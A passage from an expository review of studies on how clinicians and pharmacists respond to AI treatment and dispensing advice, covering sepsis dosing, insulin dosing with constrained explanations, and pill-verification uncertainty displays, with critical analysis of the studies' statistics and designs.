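| AI dose with explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

(The vasopressor unit is micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.)

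The AI doses changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference. The changes in the table show size but not direction, so random differences between groups of doctors also produce a positive number. The 70 mL/h change for other doctors' doses was not statistically significant, which suggests that some of the 90 and 85 mL/h changes is also random.

The explanation was a simple feature attribution that listed the five measurements closest to the average for the patient's state. This showed why the system had assigned the patient to that state, but not why it recommended the dose. If the AI Clinician had learned a dangerous dose for some state, doctors would have seen the same five measurements beside it. Several participants said the measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons.

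The experiment also could not show whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because it did not classify any doses as wrong. If the explanation had led doctors to follow good doses more closely and bad doses less closely, the average change could have stayed the same even though patients would have been better off.

Trainees rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors rated them 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed advice that came with an explanation.

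### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) included wrong advice. The researchers asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six simulated patients each, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They invented the AI recommendations and told the doctors so only afterwards. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

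In each case, the doctor examined the patient and chose the fluid and vasopressor doses. A screen then showed the AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor could revise the doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if already senior). Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

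| | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

The abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes doctors who asked for a second opinion without stopping the advice. If only stopping the advice is counted, the figures are 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice. Including requests for a second opinion would raise the figure for safe advice to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many doctors both stopped the advice and asked for a second opinion.

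If we count unsafe recommendations as wrong and safe ones as correct, the doctors caught 83% of the wrong recommendations and needlessly overrode 29% of the correct ones. This gives a *d′* of about 1.5, so they clearly distinguished the two kinds of advice. They still let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and did not ask for a second opinion on about six of those. The 29% is harder to interpret, because a dose can be safe without being the one a careful doctor would choose.

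The question about stopping a machine also describes management by exception. A doctor who had to approve each dose might refuse more advice of both kinds, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to interrupt.

Colleagues also affected the outcome. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" tried up to three times, following a script, to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted a recommendation they had planned to stop.

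### The influence of advice

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. To measure this, researchers divide the change in the doctor's dose by the change that would have matched the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

A score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means that they adopted it completely. In an invented example, a doctor first chooses 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline. The system recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The influence is

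(0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2.

The doctor has rejected four-fifths of the proposed increase, so a researcher who recorded only acceptance or rejection would count this as a caught error. But the patient receives 80% more noradrenaline than the doctor would have given without the advice. If the system had recommended 0.15, the same influence of 0.2 would have raised the dose by only 0.01. Extreme advice can therefore do more harm than moderate advice even if doctors give both the same weight.

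In the simulation, Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much safe and unsafe advice influenced doctors. But doctors changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses showed the opposite pattern, changing by 40 mL/h after unsafe advice and 80 mL/h after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these doses on a real ward.

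The formula is undefined if the advice matches the doctor's first choice, and unstable if the two are close. A doctor who moves from 0.10 to 0.13 after a recommendation of 0.11 scores 3, although the advice may have had little to do with the change. Researchers also can't tell from the score whether the influence was good, because they would need to know which advice was safe.

### What eye tracking showed

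To record what doctors looked at before prescribing, the same simulation had them wear glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. Software counted fixations, the moments when the eyes stop moving and rest on one spot, for each part of the room and the screen. The glasses gave usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors, and this group included fewer senior doctors than the full sample.

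Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed these recordings. The screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence saying how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, based on *Q*-values;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed;
- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation;
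- the three past cases that had most influenced the system's training.

Doctors fixated on the whole AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. They also did not look back at the monitor or the chart significantly more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and looked harder at the recommendation, without searching for the reason.

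The doctors looked at each of the four types of explanation three to six times as much as would be expected by chance from its size on the screen. Afterwards, they rated explanations in general 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. The number of fixations on each type did not correlate with its rating. The past cases received the most gaze for their size but scored only 1.4. They also contained the most text, so doctors may have looked at them for longer because they took longer to read.

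This illustrates a general weakness of eye tracking. A doctor may look at an explanation for a long time because it is useful, confusing or wordy, and may need only a short look at a familiar chart. Eye tracking can show that a doctor never looked at an explanation, which would rule it out as the reason they caught an error, but it cannot show whether a doctor who did look understood the explanation or used it.

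### Whether the explanations could have helped

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" doctors from unsafe advice, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Doctors made 25% more fixations on the explanations when the advice was unsafe, compared with 37% more on the whole screen. The 95% confidence intervals for fixations on the explanations were 77–111 with unsafe advice and 59–90 with safe advice, so the data are compatible with no increase or a considerable one. The researchers calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference.

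There were also few errors left for an explanation to prevent. Nineteen doctors saw two unsafe recommendations each, 38 in total. If they stopped 83% of them, as the full group did, they missed six or seven. Doctors who know the usual range of noradrenaline doses can recognise an extreme one from the number alone. An explanation might matter more for a dose that is wrong by a third, but the researchers did not test such doses.

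The simulation included no recommendations without explanations for comparison, so it is unclear whether the explanations raised the 83% rate, lowered it or had no effect. The four explanations also appeared together, so their individual effects cannot be separated.

The most serious problem is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The safety argument requires the explanation to look different when the advice is wrong. A doctor might still have noticed that the listed inputs fitted poorly with an extreme dose, but the explanation itself contained no fault that was absent from the safe version. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that varying the explanations would have required more experimental groups, and that they chose the simpler design for an early exploratory study.

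This design is unrealistic for some explanations. A system that calculated expected mortality would normally give a different figure for a huge dose than for a moderate one. The design is more realistic for the list of inputs, because the AI Clinician's explanation in the 2023 experiment also depended only on the patient's state and would have been the same for any dose. The simulation is therefore a fair test of explanations that leave out the dose, but it provides little evidence about those that would change with it.

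Better explanations might not be enough either. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which an explanation made AI advice more influential, whether the explanation was good or poor. Participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of good advice without judging its content. Nagendran and colleagues suggest testing whether doctors do the same by comparing six groups, which would combine safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Other researchers have compared sound and faulty explanations for insulin doses.

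### How doctors negotiate with advice

Interviews help explain why explanations changed doses so little. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients. The first case had no AI advice. The second added a recommendation in words, the third a feature attribution, and the fourth a chart comparing five possible treatments and how often past doctors had chosen each.

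Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the feature attribution, and said it increased their confidence more. But in all three formats they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, compared with the 33% of the time they would have agreed with it without seeing its advice. The researchers had picked cases in which the AI disagreed with most doctors, so these figures probably understate agreement in ordinary use. The formats always came in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an explanation from growing familiarity with the system.

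The recordings revealed four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan in every case |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of the advice every time |

A negotiating doctor might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, agree with both but change the amounts, or give fluid first and wait two hours before starting the vasopressor. Doctors' responses to the advice did not seem to depend on seniority. With AI advice, participants matched the usual choice of senior doctors less often (50% of decisions, against 63% without advice), though the difference was not significant. Of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. Advice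 may therefore sometimes lead doctors to choose a treatment that the AI did not recommend and that they would not have chosen without it.

Clinicians rejected many recommendations after comparing them with what they already knew. The usual guideline is to give about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, and to add a vasopressor if blood pressure does not recover. Eight participants expected the AI to follow this guideline. When the system proposed 75 mL over four hours, one doctor said, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Eleven wanted information that the system lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised.

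Explanations also sometimes led doctors to reject the AI's recommendations. One doctor did so because they could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should favour fluid over a vasopressor. Explanations are supposed to improve safety in this way, but the feature attribution chart explained only the choice of state, not the dose the doctor was questioning. The rejection may have been right, but the explanation was not good evidence for it.

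The 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues tested other kinds of information. They observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians, most of them newly independent, to think aloud about four complex cases. One display listed the features a patient shared with similar patients, much like the explanation in the 2023 prescribing experiment. The researchers did not observe it influencing anyone's reasoning. Another display listed what was unusual about the patient. For one woman, it showed a history of heart valve disease, which conflicted with a recent normal scan. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence about her heart and decided she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested.

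Showing a patient's unusual features may be more helpful because advice based on similar patients is most likely to fail when a patient differs from them. Seeing the difference gives a doctor something specific to check. Nobody knows whether the extra fluid would have been better for this woman, so the example shows closer checking but doesn't show that it caught an error.

Just mentioning a treatment also made doctors more likely to consider it. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), 12 considered giving them to one patient and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without AI information considered them. A suggestion can therefore influence a decision before the doctor has weighed the reasons for it.

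### Evidence from real wards

None of these experiments affected a real patient. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues reported that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way, but three publications from 2026 suggest that such systems are still far from routine use. Sivaraman and colleagues write that no sepsis treatment recommender of this kind has entered practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes the lack of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to adopting "AI clinicians". *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated.

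In a bedside trial, doctors could follow a recommendation in part. For example, they could give half the recommended fluid, examine the patient again and give the rest an hour later. A log that records each recommendation only as accepted or rejected would not show this. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers would need to record the dose the doctor intended before seeing the advice, the dose the patient received and any later changes. They would also need to compare patients whose doctors saw explanations with patients whose doctors did not.

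## Insulin doses with sound and faulty explanations

People with type 1 diabetes, and many with type 2, inject insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. Too much can quickly make a patient confused or unconscious. The right dose depends on food, exercise, illness and earlier doses, so patients and clinicians adjust it often. For an experiment, a correct insulin dose is easier to define than a correct vasopressor dose in intensive care. Researchers can set fixed rules or ask a panel of specialists.

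### Rules, examples or no explanation

In two experiments, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked Dutch adults without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1. Before each meal, a fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual, based on factors such as temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and divided the participants into three groups:

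- One group saw rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30.
- Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right.
- The third saw only the advice.

The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice situations, they saw 30 new ones, predicted what the system would advise and picked the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules picked the right factor significantly more often than the other groups. Even people without explanations were right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. People who had seen rules also rated their own understanding of the system higher, but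 these ratings did not correlate with scores on either test.

The second experiment tested how 45 other people used the advice. They made 18 practice decisions, with feedback after each one, and then 30 more. The advice was wrong a third of the time because some of the system's thresholds were incorrect. For example, temperatures above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the system applied this rule only above 31. A rule-based explanation that gave the 31-degree threshold therefore included the error, and a participant who had learned during practice that 28 degrees was hot enough could have noticed it. This makes the experiment a better test of the safety argument than the intensive care simulation, where the explanations were the same for safe and unsafe advice.

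Both groups given explanations followed the advice significantly more often than the group without, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The difference in following advice was borderline for the group shown rules (*p* = 0.049), and excluding one participant who had followed only a third of the advice affected this result.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was incorrect. They did not report acceptance separately for correct and wrong advice, but arithmetic supports their conclusion. With only two options, each extra acceptance of correct advice adds a correct decision, and each extra acceptance of wrong advice removes one. If the number of correct decisions stays the same, half of the extra acceptances must be of wrong advice. Someone who followed four more of the 30 recommendations would have accepted two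 more of the 20 correct ones and two more of the 10 wrong ones. Their needless override rate would fall by 10 percentage points and their error-catching rate by 20. The groups given explanations made slightly more correct decisions, so wrong advice may have made up less than half of their extra acceptances, but the experiment was too small to tell.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports acceptance of correct advice and overriding of wrong advice separately, for a different task. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

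### What clinicians see in Shanghai

Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them since December 2022. As He and colleagues describe it, the screen shows the patient's details, laboratory results, finger-prick glucose readings and the drugs given over the past three days. Clinicians click one window to see the recommended dose and an "Expand explanation" button to see the ten items that contributed most to it. They can therefore read the dose without opening the explanation.

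The explanation is a feature attribution related to Shapley values, but it also scores pairs of inputs, because one measurement often changes the meaning of another. For example, one patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and their glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. Together, these changes suggest that 3 units was too little, but the first version of the software scored the pair as a reason to give less insulin.

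Three specialists reviewed explanations for errors like this one, and worked with engineers to turn medical knowledge into constraints. They repeated the process until the specialists were satisfied. The final constraints were of five types:

- A rise in glucose should not count as a reason for less insulin, or a fall as a reason for more.
- Changes in other diabetes drugs should push the dose in the medically expected direction.
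- The explanation should favour glucose readings from the hours when the injection acts.
- Missing records should not receive too much weight.
- Combined changes in glucose and insulin should push the dose in the expected direction.

Like KernelSHAP, the software fits a regression to a sample of model runs. In simplified form, it chooses the attributions that minimise

(mismatch with the model's outputs) + Σ *λₖ* × (violation of constraint *k*),

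where *λₖ* sets how strictly the software enforces each constraint. The constraints change only the attributions. The model still calculates the same dose in the same way.

### Dose errors and confidence

He and colleagues tested the system with eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with about four to six. Each judged 40 cases three times, at least a week apart: without the AI, with the AI dose, and with the AI dose and its explanation. The researchers measured error as the difference from the dose a panel of three specialists recommended.

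| Information available | Mean dose error | Mean confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI dose added | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation added | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Showing the dose alone reduced the mean error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. Neither reduction was statistically significant by itself, but the two together were. He et al. suggest that doctors may be unwilling to use a black box, and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. But the dose and the explanation contributed almost equally, so the results do not show that the dose was useless without the explanation.

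The three rounds also always came in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again, although nobody told the clinicians that they were repeats. Syfrah (2024) reproduces the registry entry, which shows that the researchers registered the study in May 2024, eleven months after finishing it. The entry therefore cannot confirm that they chose their measures in advance.

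The gain in accuracy was significant for junior clinicians but not for senior ones. Adding the explanation to the dose improved senior clinicians' accuracy only modestly but significantly raised their confidence, which could lead them to check less before approving a dose.

The study does not give an error-catching rate, because the researchers did not sort the AI doses into correct and wrong ones. A lower average error can also hide serious mistakes. If an explanation moved clinicians' doses 0.2 units closer to the right dose in nine cases and 1 unit further away in the tenth, the average error would still fall by 0.08 units.

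Doctors on real wards rarely refuse such advice, according to two trials that did not test explanations. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a 2023 trial of the underlying dosing model in 16 patients, in which physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. In a larger randomised trial of an earlier dosing tool from the same group, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommended doses. Glucose control was no worse than when senior specialists chose the doses, so most of the advice was probably sound. But if even 2% of the doses had been wrong, the eight refusals could have caught only about half of the roughly 15 errors.

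### Shuffled explanations

He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations in ten cases. They shuffled the contributions among the inputs, so that a high glucose reading might appear with the contribution that belonged to the patient's age. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible case. The clinicians first decided alone, then with the AI dose, and finally with the dose and the shuffled explanation, which they did not know was faulty.

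The researchers scored the effect on each clinician by combining dose accuracy with confidence. With nonsensical explanations, the benefit seen with the real ones shrank and in some cases became a harm, and the effect was worst for junior clinicians. Ten cases and eight clinicians are too few for a precise estimate. The combined score is also hard to interpret. Losing confidence is a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation, but it could worsen the score of a doctor who kept a good dose.

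Most importantly, this was a test of bad explanations and not of bad doses:

| | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own dose | 40 cases | 10 cases |
| Deliberately wrong dose | Not tested | Not tested |

The safety argument concerns a wrong dose with a real explanation. A junior doctor who moved away from a good dose because the reasons were absurd would have overridden it needlessly, but the same behaviour would have caught an error if the dose had been wrong. Accepting the absurd reasons and adjusting the dose to fit them would be a more serious problem. The combined score does not distinguish between these two responses.

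Junior clinicians may be more vulnerable because they use explanations differently. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of another medical system, senior clinicians searched the patient's data to test the model's logic, while juniors relied more on its summary. The recordings covered only nine seniors and three juniors.

Faulty explanations can also do harm after the decision. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations beside correct advice led people to pick up flawed reasoning, with effects that lasted after they stopped working with the AI. A trainee could therefore give the right dose but learn a wrong reason for it. The quality of an explanation does not always matter so much. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), AI verdicts on health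 statements changed people's beliefs about as much with a bad explanation as with none, and receiving any advice had a much larger effect than receiving a better explanation.

### Whether medical constraints can hide faults

The Shanghai constraints could make an explanation look right when the model is wrong. In an invented example, a faulty model takes 0.6 units off the dose because the patient's glucose has risen. Without constraints, the attribution *α* for the rise would be −0.6, and a clinician who saw it would have good reason to doubt the dose. If the software penalises negative values, it might minimise

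(*α* + 0.6)² + *λα*²,

where the second term applies only when *α* is negative. The solution is *α* = −0.6 ÷ (1 + *λ*). If *λ* is 9, the attribution shrinks to −0.06 and may drop out of the ten items on the screen, but the model still takes 0.6 units off the dose.

Real models develop faults of this kind. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (2023), Prendin, Pavan and colleagues trained two neural networks to forecast one patient's glucose. The networks' average errors 30 minutes ahead were almost identical, at 15.20 and 15.44 mg/dL. But SHAP charts showed that the slightly more accurate network had learned that insulin raises glucose. The patient usually took insulin with meals, so the network had not separated the effects of the two.

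The fault mattered when the researchers used the networks to recommend extra insulin in simulations of five periods after meals. The faulty network never recommended any, even though glucose was often too high. With the sounder network, the median share of time in the target range rose from 60.9% to 80.7%. A rule forcing insulin's attribution to be negative would have hidden this fault from anyone reading the charts. Prendin and colleagues instead built medical knowledge into the sounder network, which first estimates how much insulin and carbohydrate is still active in the body. This changed the forecasts as well as the explanations.

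He and colleagues constrained the explanations because attribution methods rely on computation alone and their results can contradict medical knowledge, which may confuse or mislead clinicians. When they applied two standard methods to their dosing model, SHAP showed no significant relationship between age and dose, and integrated gradients showed none between kidney function and dose, although age and kidney function are both medically relevant. They based the constraints on guidelines and established knowledge so that one doctor's habits would not shape the explanations. As further safeguards, they limit the display to ten items, let clinicians hide it and call for continued monitoring by the hospital.

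Sampling error will make some items in an explanation point the wrong way, and using the constraints to correct them brings the explanation closer to what the model computed. But if the model really does reduce insulin when glucose rises, the correction makes the explanation less faithful. Since the dosing model's mean error was only about one unit, many of the items that pointed the wrong way may well have come from sampling error. This is least likely in the cases where the model is wrong, which are the ones the clinician needs to catch.

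A direct test would be to remove the glucose rise from the patient's data, rerun the model and see which way the dose moves. He et al. scrambled inputs across the whole dataset and found that earlier insulin doses influenced the model, broadly in line with the explanations. But this cannot confirm the reasons given for an individual patient. For individual cases, they asked specialists whether each item had a medically correct input, direction and size. With the constraints, the share of items correct on all three rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

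That is a measure of plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such measures penalise a faithful explanation of a faulty model. The specialists would have marked as incorrect the item that exposed the fault in the invented example. In the hospital's own data, the constraints also raised the share of glucose readings from the relevant hours, from 30.9% to 65.4%, although the model had not changed. At most one of these figures can reflect how much the model relied on those readings.

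A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, suggests using explanations to check whether a low-glucose warning rests on plausible physiology or on unstable model behaviour. Constraints that make every explanation plausible would defeat that purpose. As a compromise, the software could calculate the attributions with and without the constraints and alert the clinician when the two differ sharply. Both calculations could use the same model runs, so the second would add little computation. Some alerts would come from sampling error, but the clinician would know when the software had substantially changed the explanation to fit medical expectations.

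## Checking filled prescriptions in a pharmacy

Specialists can disagree about an insulin dose, but there is a definite answer to whether a vial of pills matches its prescription. University of Michigan researchers running a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists, published in 2025, therefore knew which recommendations were wrong and could report the pharmacists' decisions separately for correct and wrong advice.

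### The task

*Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (Lester, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine at the American mail-order pharmacy that supplied its photographs. A robot counts the pills into a vial and labels it, a camera photographs the contents from above, and the robot caps the vial. A pharmacist then compares the photograph with a reference image of the prescribed product and accepts or rejects the fill before it goes to the patient.

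A wrong pill can look almost identical to the right one. One manufacturer's 30 mg and 40 mg tablets of paroxetine, an antidepressant, are both round and blue with an M on one side. The 30 mg tablet has N3 on the other side and the 40 mg tablet has N4.

The Michigan group trained a neural network to identify the product in the photograph. The software recommends accepting the vial if that product matches the prescription, and rejecting it otherwise. It can err by recommending that a misfilled vial be accepted (a false approval) or that a correctly filled one be rejected (a false alarm).

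### Checkboxes and a histogram

Half of the pharmacists saw four checkboxes, for the pill's imprint (the characters stamped on it), colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting it). A green tick marked a feature that matched the prescription, and a red cross marked a mismatch. The other half saw the same checkboxes and a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. A narrow green peak indicated consistently high confidence in the pill's identity, and a flat spread of several colours indicated uncertainty.

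*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) describes focus groups in which eight pharmacists helped to design these displays. They wanted ticks because pharmacists run through a similar mental checklist and because they wanted to know what the AI had checked. But the ticks do not show what it checked, because the software identifies the pill, looks up that pill's features in a database and compares those with the features of the prescribed pill. If the prescription is for 30 mg paroxetine and the software mistakes a 40 mg tablet for it, all four boxes turn green, including the one for the imprint, even though the photograph shows the wrong imprint.

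The checkboxes are therefore plausible but not faithful, since they suggest four separate inspections when the model made a single identification. They can't reveal a false approval, but they are more useful in a false alarm, because a red cross beside "imprint" gives the pharmacist something specific to check in the photograph.

The prototype from the focus groups also showed the model's second most likely pill. The trial did not include this feature, which might have alerted a pharmacist to a look-alike.

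### Results by type of advice

Each pharmacist checked 100 vials with AI help and 100 different vials without it. Of the 100 checked with AI help, 76 were filled correctly and 24 were misfilled. The table gives Lester and colleagues' figures for how often pharmacists made the right decision. The unaided figures cover all the correct fills, or all the misfills, checked without AI.

| AI advice | Cases per person | No AI | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
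|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a correct fill | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rejects a misfill | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approves a misfill (false approval) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rejects a correct fill (false alarm) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All vials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

There is very little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the histogram protected pharmacists against false approvals. Each pharmacist saw only two false approvals, so each group of 15 made 30 such decisions. The group with the histogram rejected the vial in 25 of them, and the group without it in 23. Even if the 30 decisions in each group were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 percentage points worse with the histogram to 27 points better.

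The other rows are based on 240 to 900 decisions per group. When the AI recommended rejection, pharmacists with the histogram rejected more misfilled vials and fewer correct ones. When it recommended acceptance, they rejected more vials of both kinds. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more likely to reject vials whatever the AI advised. That explanation fits the results when the AI recommended acceptance, but not when it wrongly recommended rejection, because the histogram group then rejected fewer correct vials than the checkbox group.

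With the rows combined, pharmacists with the histogram caught about 86% of the AI's wrong recommendations, against 81% for those with checkboxes alone, but needlessly overrode 5.4% of its correct ones, against 2.8%. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, was about 2.7, compared with 2.8, so the histogram made them more likely to disagree with the AI but no better overall at judging its advice.

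The histogram may still be worthwhile because pharmacists missed fewer misfills with it. Per 100 vials, the average pharmacist let through 4.5 misfills without AI, 2.3 with checkboxes and 1.2 with the histogram, and rejected 4.1, 3.5 and 5.7 correct vials, respectively. Overall accuracy was highest with checkboxes because it treats giving a patient the wrong drug as no worse than having to recheck a correct vial.

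False alarms made both groups less accurate than unaided pharmacists. Both groups rejected correct vials that they would probably have accepted without the AI.

With only 15 people in each group, chance differences between the pharmacists could also account for some of these results. Those who saw the histogram averaged 36 years old, and the others averaged 43. Only one person in the histogram group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. The comparison with unaided work is uncertain too, because the two blocks used different photographs.

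### Eye movements and trust

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used webcams to record where the same pharmacists looked. When the AI's panels were on the screen, 19–26% of fixations went to them. Pharmacists still looked longest at the photograph of the filled vial, for a median of 0.80 seconds both without AI and with the checkboxes, and 0.92 seconds with the histogram. In half of the trials with a histogram, they looked at it last before deciding.

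They looked at the photograph for longer when the advice was wrong (1.30 seconds, against 0.81 when it was right). They may have noticed a problem and checked more carefully. But the advice was usually wrong because the AI had misidentified the pill, and pills that a model misidentifies may also take a person longer to recognise.

The two papers studied the same 30 people but favour different designs. Tsai and colleagues favour the checkboxes alone because the histogram may overload the user. Lester and colleagues favour the histogram, partly because pharmacists who had it decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster, depending on the type of advice. Those pharmacists were also younger, which might explain some of the difference in speed.

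The pharmacists also rated their trust in the AI after every vial. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust at the end of the session was significantly higher with the histogram, though average trust over the session was not. When the AI correctly rejected a misfill, trust rose among pharmacists with checkboxes alone and fell among those with the histogram. The histogram showed a wide spread of predictions in 16 of those 22 cases. One pharmacist said that red in the plot "made me double check and decreased my confidence for sure". Although their trust fell, the histogram group made more correct decisions in these cases.

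### Uncertainty instead of reasons

An uncertainty display is meant to improve safety by prompting the user to look harder when the model's confidence is low. Unlike an explanation, it doesn't require the user to follow the model's reasons or compare them with what they know. That suits a pharmacist who has a few seconds per vial and can verify the pill directly from the photograph. However, it works only if the model's confidence is lower when its advice is wrong.

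This condition was not met for the most dangerous errors in the trial. According to Kim and colleagues, the histograms showed high certainty when the AI approved misfilled vials and a solid green bar every time it approved a correct one. A pharmacist could not have used the histogram to tell the two apart. If the histogram helped with false approvals, it probably did so by reminding pharmacists that the AI could be wrong, and a general reminder also produces more needless overrides.

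A second difficulty is that the histogram showed the model's confidence in which pill it had identified, while the pharmacist needed its confidence that the vial was wrong. In a hypothetical example, the model splits most of its probability between two strengths of a blood pressure drug and gives almost none to the antidepressant on the label. The histogram is wide and colourful, although the recommendation to reject the vial is nearly certain. Displaying the probability that the vial matches the prescription would avoid this confusion.

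The model's stated probabilities also need to be calibrated, so that predictions given a probability of 75%, for instance, are right 75% of the time. In their 2021 study, Lester and colleagues found that predictions given probabilities between 70% and 80% were right 89% of the time. A pharmacist who took those probabilities literally would recheck more vials than necessary.

Some pharmacists in the focus groups wanted to use the model's confidence to decide which vials a person should check. The AI would approve low-risk prescriptions when it was confident and pass the rest to a pharmacist. Vials the AI wrongly approved with confidence would then reach patients without any human check. People may also not reliably correct the AI's errors in the uncertain cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 low-confidence items, of which the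 AI had answered 76 wrongly. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

### How rarely a working pharmacist would meet an error

The model normally identifies about 98.5% of photographs correctly. At that rate, each pharmacist would have needed to check thousands of vials to encounter enough errors, so the researchers selected more of the photographs it got wrong, lowering its accuracy in the trial to 79%. Its advice was right slightly more often, in 82% of cases, because it can misidentify the contents of a misfilled vial and still correctly advise rejecting it.

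The average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. Estimates of dispensing error rates range from 0.25% of prescriptions, in a study of wrong drugs, strengths and labels, to 1.5% in one systematic review and 2.4% in another, which Tsai and colleagues cite. None of them measures exactly how many misfills reach the pharmacist's screen, but they allow a rough calculation. The table uses the two lower estimates and assumes that the model errs on 1.54% of vials, misfilled or not, and that each error reverses its advice.

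| Expected number per 1,215 vials | Trial conditions | 1.5% misfilled | 0.25% misfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
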